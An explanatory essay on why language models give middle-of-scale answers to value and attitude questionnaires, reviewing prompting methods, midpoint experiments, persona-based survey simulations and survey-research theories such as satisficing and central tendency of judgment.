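# Why language models give neutral answers to value questionnaires, and how to correct for it

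## Value questionnaires and the several meanings of a neutral score

A value questionnaire is a list of statements or short descriptions that a person rates, so that researchers can work out what matters to that person. Psychologists and survey organisations wrote the well-known ones for humans. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers want to know whether a model that millions of people consult favours one side in political or moral disputes. Others want cheap substitutes for human survey respondents. In both kinds of study, models often score near the middle of the scale. These scores are hard to interpret, partly because "neutral" covers several different patterns of answers.

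### Three questionnaires and their middle answers

The World Values Survey is an academic project that interviews representative samples of people around the world. In its seventh wave, which began in 2017, interviewers read out statements such as "Work is a duty towards society", and respondents chose one of five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. A set of ordered answers like this is called a rating scale, or Likert scale, and its middle answer is the midpoint. Sometimes few people choose the midpoint. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue record of the Egyptian data, shows that 56 of 1,200 people chose it in response to a statement that men should have more right to scarce jobs than women.

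Other questions in the same survey have no middle option. The statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" has four possible answers. Many others use a scale from 1 to 10, where the centre, 5.5, is not an option.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, described in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), measures values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two and asks "How much like you is this person?" One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich", and respondents who say they are like this person score higher on the value of power. The six answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The scale has no midpoint, and its arithmetic middle is a poor substitute. If the answers count from 1 to 6, then 3.5 falls between "somewhat like me" and "a little like me", so a respondent with that average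 has claimed a mild resemblance to the people in the portraits. Schwartz wants to measure how important each value is relative to a person's other values. He noticed that some people habitually use the middle of the scale, and he recommends correcting for such habits before comparing respondents.

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Like the portrait questionnaire, it has an even-numbered scale, meaning one without a midpoint. Respondents choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, and the quiz places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). A review in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 articles that had used the quiz on language models by February 2024.

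### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Researchers give a model a questionnaire as a prompt, the text it responds to. Röttger and colleagues built their prompts from up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, the proposition, the list of answers, and a forcing prompt, which is an instruction to pick one of the listed answers. Their mildest forcing prompt was "Only answer with the label." The harshest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

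Researchers force models to choose an answer because the models often would not choose one otherwise. When not forced, the most compliant of the ten models in that January 2024 study gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers at all. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) therefore included "You must pick one of the answer options" in every prompt when giving nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey.

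Some prompts, such as the rating-scale template in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), include a separate code for a respondent who cannot decide. Without such a code, the midpoint is the closest option to "no opinion". A midpoint answer from someone who has no opinion is a hidden don't-know. Human surveys contain these too. World Values Survey interviewers, for example, are not allowed to read out "don't know" and record it only if the respondent volunteers it.

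The researcher also decides how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), who developed *QSTN*, a software package for running such surveys, distinguish three arrangements: each question in a fresh conversation, all questions one after another in the same conversation, or the whole battery in a single prompt. In the second and third, the model can see its earlier answers when it gives later ones, which can change the results. In their simulation of American survey respondents with Llama 3.3 70B, answers from the single prompt matched those of real subgroups about 8% better than answers from fresh conversations did.

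Researchers then have to turn the output into a number, usually by letting the model write an answer and extracting the label from the text. Because most models answer with some randomness, careful researchers repeat each question. Rupprecht and colleagues asked every version of every question 25 times. The alternative is to skip the written answer and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1", "2" and so on as its next word. The two methods can agree closely. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model the same 300 statements and scenarios 30 times. For the seven models whose probabilities he could see, the average of the written answers correlated at 0.999 with the average implied by the probabilities. The methods don't always agree this well, and the choice between them matters for correcting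 scores.

All this applies both when the model answers as itself and when the researcher gives it a persona, a description of a person whose answers it should produce. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran the Political Compass Test on seven models with 200,000 invented personas and compared the results with the models' default positions. Larger models covered more of the political map when given personas. So a model's default score is weak evidence of the range of positions it can produce on request.

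A midpoint answer also means something different when a model answers as a persona than when it answers as itself. If the persona describes a real survey respondent, the researcher can look up what that respondent said, and a 3 in place of a 5 is an error. When the model answers as itself, there is no recorded answer to check against, and the nearest substitute is its behaviour elsewhere.

### Four results that pass for neutral

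A model's answers can be neutral in several senses. In the simplest, the model chooses the midpoint. Its answers may also average near the middle, even if none of them is the midpoint. They may have a narrow spread, with nearly every statement rated alike, though the ratings can cluster at 4 as easily as at 3. Or the model may decline to take a side, saying that it has no opinions or that the answer depends. The neutrality rate is the share of answers in which the model declines to take a side, when the format allows it.

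Reports of "neutral" models often give only an average score, which hides most of the differences between the meanings of a neutral score. Suppose three models rate the same statements from 1 to 5.

| How the model answers | Average | Share of 3s | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 and 5 equally often | 3 | 0% | 2 |
| At random, each number equally often | 3 | 20% | 1.41 |

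The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, distinguishes the three models but leaves the second ambiguous. That model might answer 5 to half of the statements and 1 to the other half on every run, which would mean it has firm views on all of them, or it might switch between 5 and 1 on each statement from run to run, which would mean it has no stable view on any. Both patterns produce the same overall average and standard deviation, so telling them apart requires presenting each statement several times and examining the answers to each one separately.

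A fourth model declines every question, so it has no average until the researcher decides how to treat the refusals. Dropping them removes the model from the comparison, while coding them as 3 gives it the same scores as the model that always chose the midpoint.

Real models come close to some of these caricatures. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory, and five returned the same number for every item. *GYROval* (2026) cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that resembles the random answerer: model choices become closer to uniformly random once researchers adjust for the order and labels of the options.

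### Terms from survey research

Survey researchers found most of these patterns in people before they were found in language models. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, defines a response style as a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the question is about. Preferring the midpoint is one such style, and acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, is another. Central tendency bias means answering closer to the middle than one's view warrants, so the term applies only if the respondent has a view.

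Socially desirable responding is a shift toward answers that other people would approve of. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown point out in *Response biases* that, unlike a response style, it requires the respondent to read and understand the statement first. If people approve of chatbots that keep out of politics, a language model's socially desirable answer to a political statement may be the midpoint.

A reverse-keyed item is a statement that counts against the trait or value being measured when the respondent agrees with it. In a neuroticism questionnaire, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, while "I worry about things" is not. The scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, so on a 1 to 5 scale a 5 becomes a 1. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a model that answers 5 to everything will score exactly 3, even though it never chose the midpoint.

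Post-training, which has no counterpart in human surveys, is the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, which can include how it handles controversial subjects.

### Neutrality and moderation

Someone who presents a dispute neutrally and someone who holds a moderate position can both score 3 on a five-point scale. For example, the Political Compass Test includes the proposition that the rich are too highly taxed. A neutral presenter explains what each side argues and withholds a verdict, but may privately hold any view, as teachers and civil servants do. A moderate gives a verdict, perhaps that the top rate is slightly too high but should stay roughly where it is. That verdict can be mistaken, it has opponents on both sides, and the moderate may defend it forcefully.

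The wording of a scale affects whether a neutral score looks more like abstention or compromise. "Neither agree nor disagree" suits a person who is abstaining. The World Values Survey's economic questions instead have opposing statements at the two ends of the scale. One question puts more equal incomes at 1 and greater incentives for individual effort at 10. Respondents whose views fall in between are invited to pick a number in between, so a 5 looks more like a compromise.

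A model can say it has no opinion and still argue for one side. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers that models gave when they were not forced to choose. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. The model argued for both sides in 63 answers and for only one side in 22, so at least 17 of the one-sided answers also disclaimed an opinion.

### Four explanations and what a mistake would cost

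The satisficing explanation, named after a theory about human respondents, is that the model picks the middle as a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one. Survey researchers already count "neutral responding" as a sign of satisficing in people, for example in *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* The training explanation is that post-training has taught the model to stay out of disputes, which it does on a rating scale by choosing the midpoint. The moderation explanation is that the answers accurately report a moderate or undecided view. The artefact explanation is that the format and the scoring produce a middle score from answers that were not neutral.

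These explanations can all be true of different models, or of one model on different questions, but they call for different actions from an auditor. Suppose a public broadcaster wants a chatbot to answer questions about an election, and the model gives every political statement a neutral 3. If post-training taught it to answer rating scales this way, an auditor who takes the 3s for even-handedness may approve a model whose ordinary replies lean to one side. An auditor could also mistake moderate views for evasion, add a forcing prompt, and publish the resulting lean as the model's hidden politics.

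There is good reason to worry about the first mistake, because questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly. Contreras compared 25 models' reports of their own habits, such as caution and verbosity, with people's ratings of their actual replies, and found an average correlation of 0.09. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined values in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They ranked ten values in eight models, first from the models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then from the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions. Rankings from two versions of the questionnaire agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaire and reply rankings was only about 0.3. An auditor could therefore get much the same ranking from a second questionnaire and still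 know little about the values in the replies that users see.

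## How far language models lean toward the middle of the scale

Researchers have measured the lean toward the middle in two ways. Some add or remove a midpoint on the scale and check whether a model's answers change. Others count how often models choose the middle answer and compare the count with people's answers to the same statements. The best data from the first method come from value questions, but the models date from 2024. The best data from the second method are newer, but the models were playing employees in a workplace survey, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own values.

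### Adding and removing a midpoint

Rupprecht and colleagues drew their 62 questions from ten themes in the World Values Survey, including trust in other people, confidence in institutions and whether various acts are morally justifiable. They asked each question in 12 conditions. Some conditions changed the wording, with typos, synonyms or paraphrases, and others changed the list of answers. They asked nine models, none with a persona, each question 25 times per condition, which made 167,400 interviews of one question and one answer each.

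For the midpoint test, the researchers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write a middle answer for every scale that lacked one. For example, a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important at all" gained "neutral" as the third of five answers. Where a scale already had a midpoint, they removed it and renumbered the rest. They then measured how far each model's average answer was from the centre of the scale. In the table below, a negative change means the average was closer to the centre when a midpoint was available.

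| Scales compared | Models closer to the centre with a midpoint | Change in distance, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 answers | 6 of 9 | −0.50 to +0.42 |
| 4 and 5 answers | 9 of 9 | −0.53 to −0.16 |
| 10 and 11 answers | 6 of 9 | −2.28 to +1.60 |

Only the comparison of four-answer and five-answer scales gave the same result for every model, with an average shift of about 0.3 points. The models disagreed on shorter and longer scales. Rupprecht and colleagues' numbers support a weaker link between this disagreement and model size than they claim. They report that larger models, among which they count Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B, moved toward the centre on every kind of scale, while smaller ones were inconsistent. But Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 1.5 6B also moved toward the centre every time, and Mistral 7B is about the same size as Qwen2.5 7B, which did not. The three smallest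 models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, each moved away from the centre at least once. The two small Llama models also changed their answers a good deal between repetitions of the same question, so some of their inconsistency may be noise.

Adding a midpoint also reduced non-response, which Rupprecht and colleagues define as either "don't know" or unusable output, in seven of the nine models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 10.6% to 2.5% overall, and from 34% to 5% on questions about elections. So some of the new midpoint answers probably replaced non-answers, which would make them hidden don't-knows. Because the averages include only valid answers, part of the measured shift may come from questions that were missing from a model's average when the scale had no midpoint.

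The same study found that models prefer the last option in a list. When the researchers reversed the order, so that the first answer became the last, all nine models chose that answer more often. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold (in Llama 3.1 8B). People show a similar recency bias when an interviewer reads the options aloud. "Don't know" was the last option in the standard order, and when the reversal moved it to the top, Qwen2.5 7B's non-response rate fell from 40% to 8%.

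Recency bias, a preference for the last answer listed, makes it harder to measure how far a model leans toward the middle. Apart from "don't know", the last answer on a rating scale is one of the extremes, so recency bias pulls the model away from the midpoint in any single ordering. Averaging over both orderings can still produce a middle score. A model may have both biases, and its distance from the midpoint on a question then depends on which is stronger.

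### The arithmetic of adding a midpoint

Some of the shift would occur even if the model's views and habits stayed the same. On a four-point scale, the least committed answers, 2 and 3, are each half a point from the centre of 2.5. On a five-point scale, the least committed answer is the centre itself. A respondent who always picks the least committed answer therefore moves half a point closer to the centre when the scale gains a midpoint. Eight of the nine shifts between four and five answers were smaller than that, and the ninth, Llama 3.2 1B's, was 0.53 points.

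The arithmetic can also hide a shift. An answer of "rather important" is half a point from the centre of the four-point scale but a full point from the centre of the five-point scale, because the added midpoint pushes it outward. Measured from each scale's own centre, a model that never chose the midpoint would therefore seem to move half a point away from the middle. A shift of −0.3 could understate the change in which answers the model picks. The share of answers at the midpoint would be easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on the width of the scale.

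Longer scales provide a better test. On a ten-point scale, the least committed answers, 5 and 6, are again half a point from the centre, but this is only a ninth of the distance to the end. Moving them to a new midpoint can account for a shift of at most half a point. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each shifted by 1.11 points, Mistral 7B by 1.08 and Qwen2.5 7B by 2.28. Some of their answers must have moved from further out, which is harder to explain as the same view expressed on a different scale.

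Even this evidence is limited. The percentages that Rupprecht and colleagues report imply that only 13 of the 62 questions had ten answer options, and Qwen's average excludes the many questions it did not answer. World Values Survey questions of this kind also tend to label only the two ends of the scale, so a labeled midpoint may have stood out.

### Models compared with people

Rupprecht and colleagues also tested whether the models chose the midpoint more often than they would if they picked every answer equally often. On the longer scales they usually did, and with eleven answer options every model except Llama 3.2 1B did. This shows that the models were not answering at random. Determining whether they overused the midpoint would require comparing their answers with people's answers to the same items.

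In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) made this comparison on workplace questionnaires. In spring 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees had rated 68 statements about their performance, their engagement with work and their attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile contained 11 facts, such as age, education, whether the person was a manager and how relevant recent changes at work were to them. For each profile, the model rated all 68 statements in Lithuanian as if it were that employee.

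| | Employees | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | about 38% |
| Answers at either end | 27% | about 5% |
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation) | 1.19 | 0.79 |

The models chose the midpoint 17 percentage points more often than the employees did, and the endpoints 22 points less often. All 37 models differed from the employees in both ways, but by very different amounts. The six Claude models exceeded the human midpoint rate by 23 to 27 points and the five Gemini models by 6 to 13. MiniMax M3, an open-weight Chinese model, tied for the largest excess, at 29 points, even though it ranked first on the study's overall measure of similarity to the human data. That measure also covers relationships between answers, such as whether engaged employees report better performance, and a model can reproduce these while using a narrow part of the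 scale.

The employees' answers also show why random choice is a poor benchmark. Of the 68 statements, 51 have five possible answers and 17 have seven, so someone picking at random would choose the midpoint 18.6% of the time. The employees chose it 21% of the time. With nearly 18,000 answers, that difference would be highly significant in a test that treats each answer as independent. The employees would then count as biased by the standard that the 2024 models failed, even though the models were supposed to reproduce the employees' answers.

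The 21% human rate also doesn't generalize to other questionnaires. In the Egyptian World Values Survey data, fewer than 5% of respondents chose the midpoint for the statement about men's right to scarce jobs. A model that chose it a fifth of the time would be choosing it far too often.

A model can also use too little of the scale without choosing the midpoint. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the statement "I don't like changes" in repeated runs with 30 of the profiles. The 30 employees' answers ranged from 1 to 4 and averaged 2.07, while GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs. The model's average was almost exactly right and it hardly ever chose the midpoint, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between the employees. Counting midpoint answers or comparing averages would not reveal this.

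### Attempts to widen the answers

The compression in these figures remained even though the prompt discouraged middle answers. Several models had defaulted to 3 on the five-point scales in pilot runs, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told every model to use the full scale and not to adjust its answers toward what is socially desirable.

They then gave six models a stronger instruction to use the whole scale, including the extremes, to vary their answers as a real person would, and not to be too agreeable or consistent. In a separate condition, they showed the models the complete answers of three real employees other than the ones the models were playing.

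| | Midpoint answers | Endpoint answers | Spread of one respondent's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 21% | 27% | 1.19 |
| Original prompt | 37% | 4% | 0.82 |
| Stronger instruction | 32% | 10% | 0.99 |
| Three human examples | 38% | 4% | 0.81 |

The examples had no effect. The instruction closed almost half of the gap in spread, but less than a third of the gap in midpoint use and about a quarter in endpoint use. It also made the models slightly more acquiescent, and it did not make the correlations between their answers more like those in human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the compression is structural and would not disappear with better prompting. Two prompts on six models are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the partial success of the instruction suggests that models can adjust how much of the scale they use to some extent. But a wider spread is only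 an improvement if the models give extreme answers for the right people and statements, and the results give little sign that they did.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the lowest reasoning setting in their main runs to save money. To test whether more reasoning would help, they also repeated the survey with high reasoning effort on six models and measured how far the average scores on 12 subscales moved, in standard deviations of the change. Merely repeating a run moves these averages by about 0.09. GPT-5.4 moved by 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.31, while the other four moved by between 0.08 and 0.17. High effort made three of the models more similar to the human sample overall and three less similar.

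This matters for the satisficing explanation, which predicts that a model doing more work should choose the middle of the scale less often. The experiment only partly tests that prediction, because a subscale average can stay the same while individual answers spread out, or change while they stay bunched together. Also, one of the six models, a version of Grok 4.20, reasons by default whatever the setting. Still, extra reasoning didn't reliably make the answers more like those of humans.

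### Newer models and single best guesses

Models released later in 2026 seem to be no better. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up in October, gave the same survey to 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and analysed them together with 36 from the first study. The median model chose the midpoint 38% of the time and an endpoint 3%. GPT-6 Luna chose the midpoint 45% of the time and an endpoint almost never.

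On a typical statement, the newer models' answers were 46% as spread out as human answers, compared with 56% for the older models. The paper suggests that post-training may have pushed the models toward moderate answers, but it did not test this. It describes the comparison as exploratory, and none of its comparisons between older and newer models remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore reasonable to say that the compression persists, but too early to say that it is getting worse.

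The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every answer on the scale instead of a single answer. To get a single answer, the researchers averaged the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and rounded the result. Suppose a model gives an employee a 50% chance of answering 2 and a 50% chance of answering 4. The average is 3, so the rounded answer is the midpoint, even though the model gave it a probability of zero. Drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities would give 2 half the time and 4 half the time.

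Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely each set of answers matched the human distribution, with 1 as a perfect match. Rounded answers from the decision models scored between 0.59 and 0.78, while answers drawn at random from the same probabilities scored between 0.83 and 0.96. The models' probabilities therefore reflected how a population of employees answers much better than their rounded answers did.

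Some of the compression in ordinary models may have a similar origin. The 11 facts in a profile are of little help in predicting how an employee will answer. The researchers fitted a regression to the other 163 employees and used it to predict the answers of these 100 from their profiles, and its forecasts were only 1% better than forecasts that ignored the profiles. The regression's match with the human distribution scored 0.99 when it drew answers at random from its predicted probabilities, but 0.64 when it gave a single rounded answer per statement. The median for models that write their answers was 0.75.

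A regression's rounded answers bunch together even though it has had no post-training and takes no shortcuts. This happens because the safest guess about a stranger is close to the average. A language model would bunch its answers for the same reason if it treated the survey as a guessing task and tried to minimize its error for each person. Nobody has shown that the models do this, but the possibility weakens any inference from these personas to models' own values, because a model answering as itself isn't guessing about a stranger.

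### Models answering value questions as themselves

Few studies ask current models value questions without assigning them a persona and compare how often the models and people choose the midpoint on the same items. This comparison matters most here, but the closest recent work measures something slightly different.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, without a persona. They compared the models' most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They observe that two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tend to answer at the midpoint. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer about 21% of the time, and Mistral Large less than 1%.

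Their main measure is a similarity score that favours the middle. For each question, they divide the distance between the model's answer and a person's answer by the number of options, and subtract the result from 1. If people are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 will score 0.76 on average, and one that always answers 5 will score 0.6. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.745 and 0.708. A reader could easily take this as evidence that these two models share Europeans' values more than the others do.

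Wightman and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. They conclude that people's tendency to give extreme answers does not explain the main differences they found between social groups, but that it may explain some of them for these two models. Their prompt gave the lowest and highest numbers with their labels and asked for a whole number between them, whereas some other prompts offer "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer. A 3 in response to their prompt is therefore a position on a line, and may not be an abstention.

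Instructions can also encourage middle answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers several value questionnaires, including one by Schwartz and a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, and uses separate prompts for models answering as themselves and models simulating a human. The prompt for models answering as themselves describes "a thoughtful, hedged answer" as far more useful than a refusal and asks for a single whole number. This is a sensible way to avoid missing data, but the obvious way to hedge with one number is to choose the midpoint when the scale has one. A high rate of midpoint answers under this prompt would therefore partly reflect the instruction.

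Better data would not settle how often a model should choose the midpoint. When there are no recorded answers to check the model against, the human rate shows only whether the model chooses the midpoint unusually often or rarely. People choose it for several reasons, including having no opinion, so a model that matched their rate exactly might still be choosing it for the wrong statements. A model well above the human rate might be accurately reporting that it is undecided more often than people are.

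## The satisficing explanation: the middle as a shortcut

Survey researchers have argued since the 1940s about why people choose the midpoint. One well-known explanation is that it saves effort. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing" for good-enough choices, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Much of Krosnick's theory is about bored and tired people, so it needs adapting before it can explain language models' answers. The evidence that people choose midpoints to save effort is also weaker than the theory's popularity suggests.

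### Krosnick's theory

The theory starts from the observation that a careful answer takes effort. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps: respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment from them, and choose the answer that fits the judgment. Someone rating the statement "Work is a duty towards society" might first settle whether "work" includes raising children, then remember an unemployed friend and her own tax bill, weigh the two, and decide that her view is closer to "agree" than to "agree strongly".

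People who don't want to do all this can take one of two shortcuts. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps but do some carelessly, for instance by stopping at the first belief that comes to mind. They may choose the midpoint because they thought of one point for the statement and one against, and then stopped. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment and choose an answer that will look reasonable. They may choose "neither agree nor disagree" because it seems to need no defence.

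*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* lists three kinds of causes of satisficing: the difficulty of the question, the respondent's ability to answer it well, and the respondent's motivation to do so. A vague statement with several clauses is harder to rate than a short, concrete one. People are better able to answer well if they are more educated or have already thought about the subject. They are more motivated when the subject interests them, and they lose motivation during a long questionnaire.

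Tests of these causes have had mixed results. *Satisficing*, a study of how people rated the qualities they value in children, linked satisficing to lower cognitive sophistication but not to caring little about the subject. It also found that satisficing can badly distort the correlations researchers calculate from such ratings. *Personality and survey satisficing*, by Sturgis and Brunton-Smith, treated personality as a component of motivation and examined three behaviours: choosing the midpoint, giving the same answer to a whole series of statements, and answering "don't know". Conscientiousness and agreeableness had large effects on how prone people were to satisfice, in both face-to-face interviews and self-completed questionnaires. But a study that counts midpoint answers as satisficing can't show how many of them save effort.

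### Hollingworth's central tendency of judgment

In 1910 the American psychologist Harry Hollingworth described a different bias toward the middle, which he called the central tendency of judgment. He had people reproduce magnitudes, such as the length of an arm movement, and they made the small ones too large and the large ones too small. Their estimates shifted toward the average of the series, so they overestimated a given length when the others were longer and underestimated it when the others were shorter.

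A person can show this drift even while working as hard as possible. If their impression of a length is unreliable, moving the estimate partway toward the average of the series will usually make it more accurate.

The two effects can also pull ratings toward different points on the scale. Suppose someone rates the seriousness of ten crimes from 1 to 11, and nearly all of them are grave. Hollingworth's effect would pull the ratings toward the average for the ten crimes, which might be 9. A satisficer who picks the midpoint would answer 6, whatever the crimes. A researcher can therefore separate the two effects by choosing statements whose average rating is far from the midpoint.

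By this test, at least one result from the Lithuanian workplace survey looks more like Hollingworth's effect. GPT-5.4 mini's answers to "I don't like changes" collapsed to the employees' average, about a full point below the middle of the scale, so a shortcut to the midpoint can't explain them. The analogy isn't exact, since Hollingworth's subjects had just experienced the series they were averaging, while the model would have had to learn the typical answer in training.

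### What experiments on offering a midpoint can and cannot show

Most early research on the midpoint used split-ballot experiments, in which researchers offer a middle option to only a random half of respondents. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known ones in 1980 and 1981. They asked Americans, for example, whether marijuana laws should be stricter or less strict, with or without the option of keeping them as they were. More people gave that middle answer when it was offered. In telephone surveys, between 11% and 49% of respondents choose a middle option when they hear it but would not volunteer it, according to Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*.

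Schuman and Presser found that removing the middle option made little difference to the balance between the two sides or to how the answers correlated with other variables. A 1990 replication by mail had similar results. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) and Bishop (1987) did find changes in their experiments, but these were small and went in no consistent direction.

None of this shows why people chose the middle. For example, 50 of 100 people might agree and 50 disagree when there is no middle option, while 40 agree, 40 disagree and 20 choose the middle when there is one. The 20 may have been neutral all along and picked a side more or less at random when they had to. The same counts would result if they had real but weak leanings and the middle option let them avoid working these out. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith make this criticism in *Middle alternatives revisited* and add that a mixture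 of the two groups would also fit the counts. The 20 could also be people with no opinion at all.

Rupprecht and colleagues added and removed midpoints for nine language models. Their experiment has the same structure and therefore the same weakness. It shows that models use a midpoint when one is offered, which is compatible with satisficing, neutrality and having no view.

A more informative test is whether removing the midpoint improves the data. If most midpoint answers were shortcuts, forcing people to choose a side should bring out real views. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) examined four types of questions in six American telephone surveys. Leaving out the middle option made the data worse when it was "about equally" in a comparison of two conditions, and when it was "fair". Leaving it out never improved the data for questions about how much of something there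 is, rather than which of two sides is right. These results suggest that many people who choose such middle options mean what they say.

### Asking people which way they lean

Another way to look for hidden views is to ask people at the midpoint a second question. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, did this with data from four American surveys. Respondents first answered a question with three options, such as whether they approved of President Bush's performance, disapproved, or neither. Those who took a side then said how strongly they felt, and those in the middle said whether they leaned toward one side or neither.

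Malhotra and colleagues then checked how well the answers predicted related opinions, such as how many dollars the government should spend on the military. They put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much the related opinion changed from one end of the attitude scale to the other. The table shows how the average estimate changed with each follow-up question. A positive number means the follow-up made the answers more informative.

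| Survey | After asking how strongly people took a side | After also asking people in the middle which way they leaned |
|---|---|---|
| Harris Interactive, 2006 | +0.037 | −0.008 |
| National Election Studies pilot, 2006 | +0.097 | −0.024 |
| National Election Studies pilot, 1989 | +0.051 | −0.011 |
| National Election Studies, 1990 | +0.027 | −0.010 |

Asking how strongly people felt helped in every survey, but asking people in the middle which way they leaned never did, and in the 2006 pilot it made the answers significantly less informative. It made no difference whether the midpoint was worded exactly ("neither increased nor decreased"), as in the two 2006 surveys, or loosely ("about the same"), as in the older ones. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that, on balance, the people at the midpoint belonged there.

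This test could miss some satisficers. Someone who chose the middle to avoid thinking could say "I don't lean either way" for the same reason, or make up a leaning on the spot that would predict nothing. So the result shows that a follow-up question doesn't uncover hidden views, which is slightly weaker than showing that there are none. It is still evidence against the idea that people at the midpoint have opinions they could easily report but don't bother to.

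Malhotra and colleagues mention one exception. Americans who call themselves independents but say they are closer to one party vote much like that party's weaker supporters, so their middle answer hides a leaning that affects behaviour. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that party identification is different because it combines attitudes toward two parties with a separate wish to be independent, whereas their other questions concerned a single object. The exception may be relevant to value questionnaires, since many value statements also weigh one thing against another, such as equality against incentives.

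### "Don't know" as a shortcut

The clearest evidence for satisficing concerns the "no opinion" answer rather than the middle one. Many survey researchers used to recommend offering this option explicitly, so that people without a view would not invent one. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested this advice in nine experiments within three household surveys. People were most likely to choose the option if they had little education or put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the survey. The theory predicts satisficing under these same conditions.

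The option also did not improve the quality of the answers. If it removed made-up opinions, the answers collected without it should have been less stable over time and less sensitive to meaningful changes in the question. Krosnick and colleagues found neither difference. They conclude that the option may cause researchers to miss some real opinions.

They found that people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. Satisficing could explain this if people make less effort when nobody is listening. But it is also embarrassing to tell an interviewer that you have no view on a public issue, and answering secretly avoids that. A British study soon applied this second explanation to the midpoint.

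### What British respondents meant by "neither"

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith suspected that many people who choose "neither agree nor disagree" have no opinion. The phrase is literally true of them, since a person who knows nothing about a politician neither agrees nor disagrees that the politician is doing a good job. An option such as "keep the laws as they are" is different because it describes an actual policy. Schuman and Presser had mostly studied middle options like this, so their results may not apply to the wording most surveys use now.

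In April and May 2008, interviewers for the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 3,113 people in Britain face to face. They asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether "the advantages of genetically modified foods outweigh any dangers". Each question had five options, with a "neither" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the respondents' card, but interviewers recorded it if someone said it.

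Interviewers then asked everyone who chose the midpoint why they had chosen it. Respondents could answer "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", or neither. If they answered "neither", interviewers asked them to explain in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations. Most of the explanations amounted to having no opinion, for example because the respondent lacked information.

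| | European Commission | Nanotechnology | Modified foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who chose the midpoint | 30% | 12% | 27% |
| Respondents who said "don't know" unprompted | 29% | 30% | 18% |
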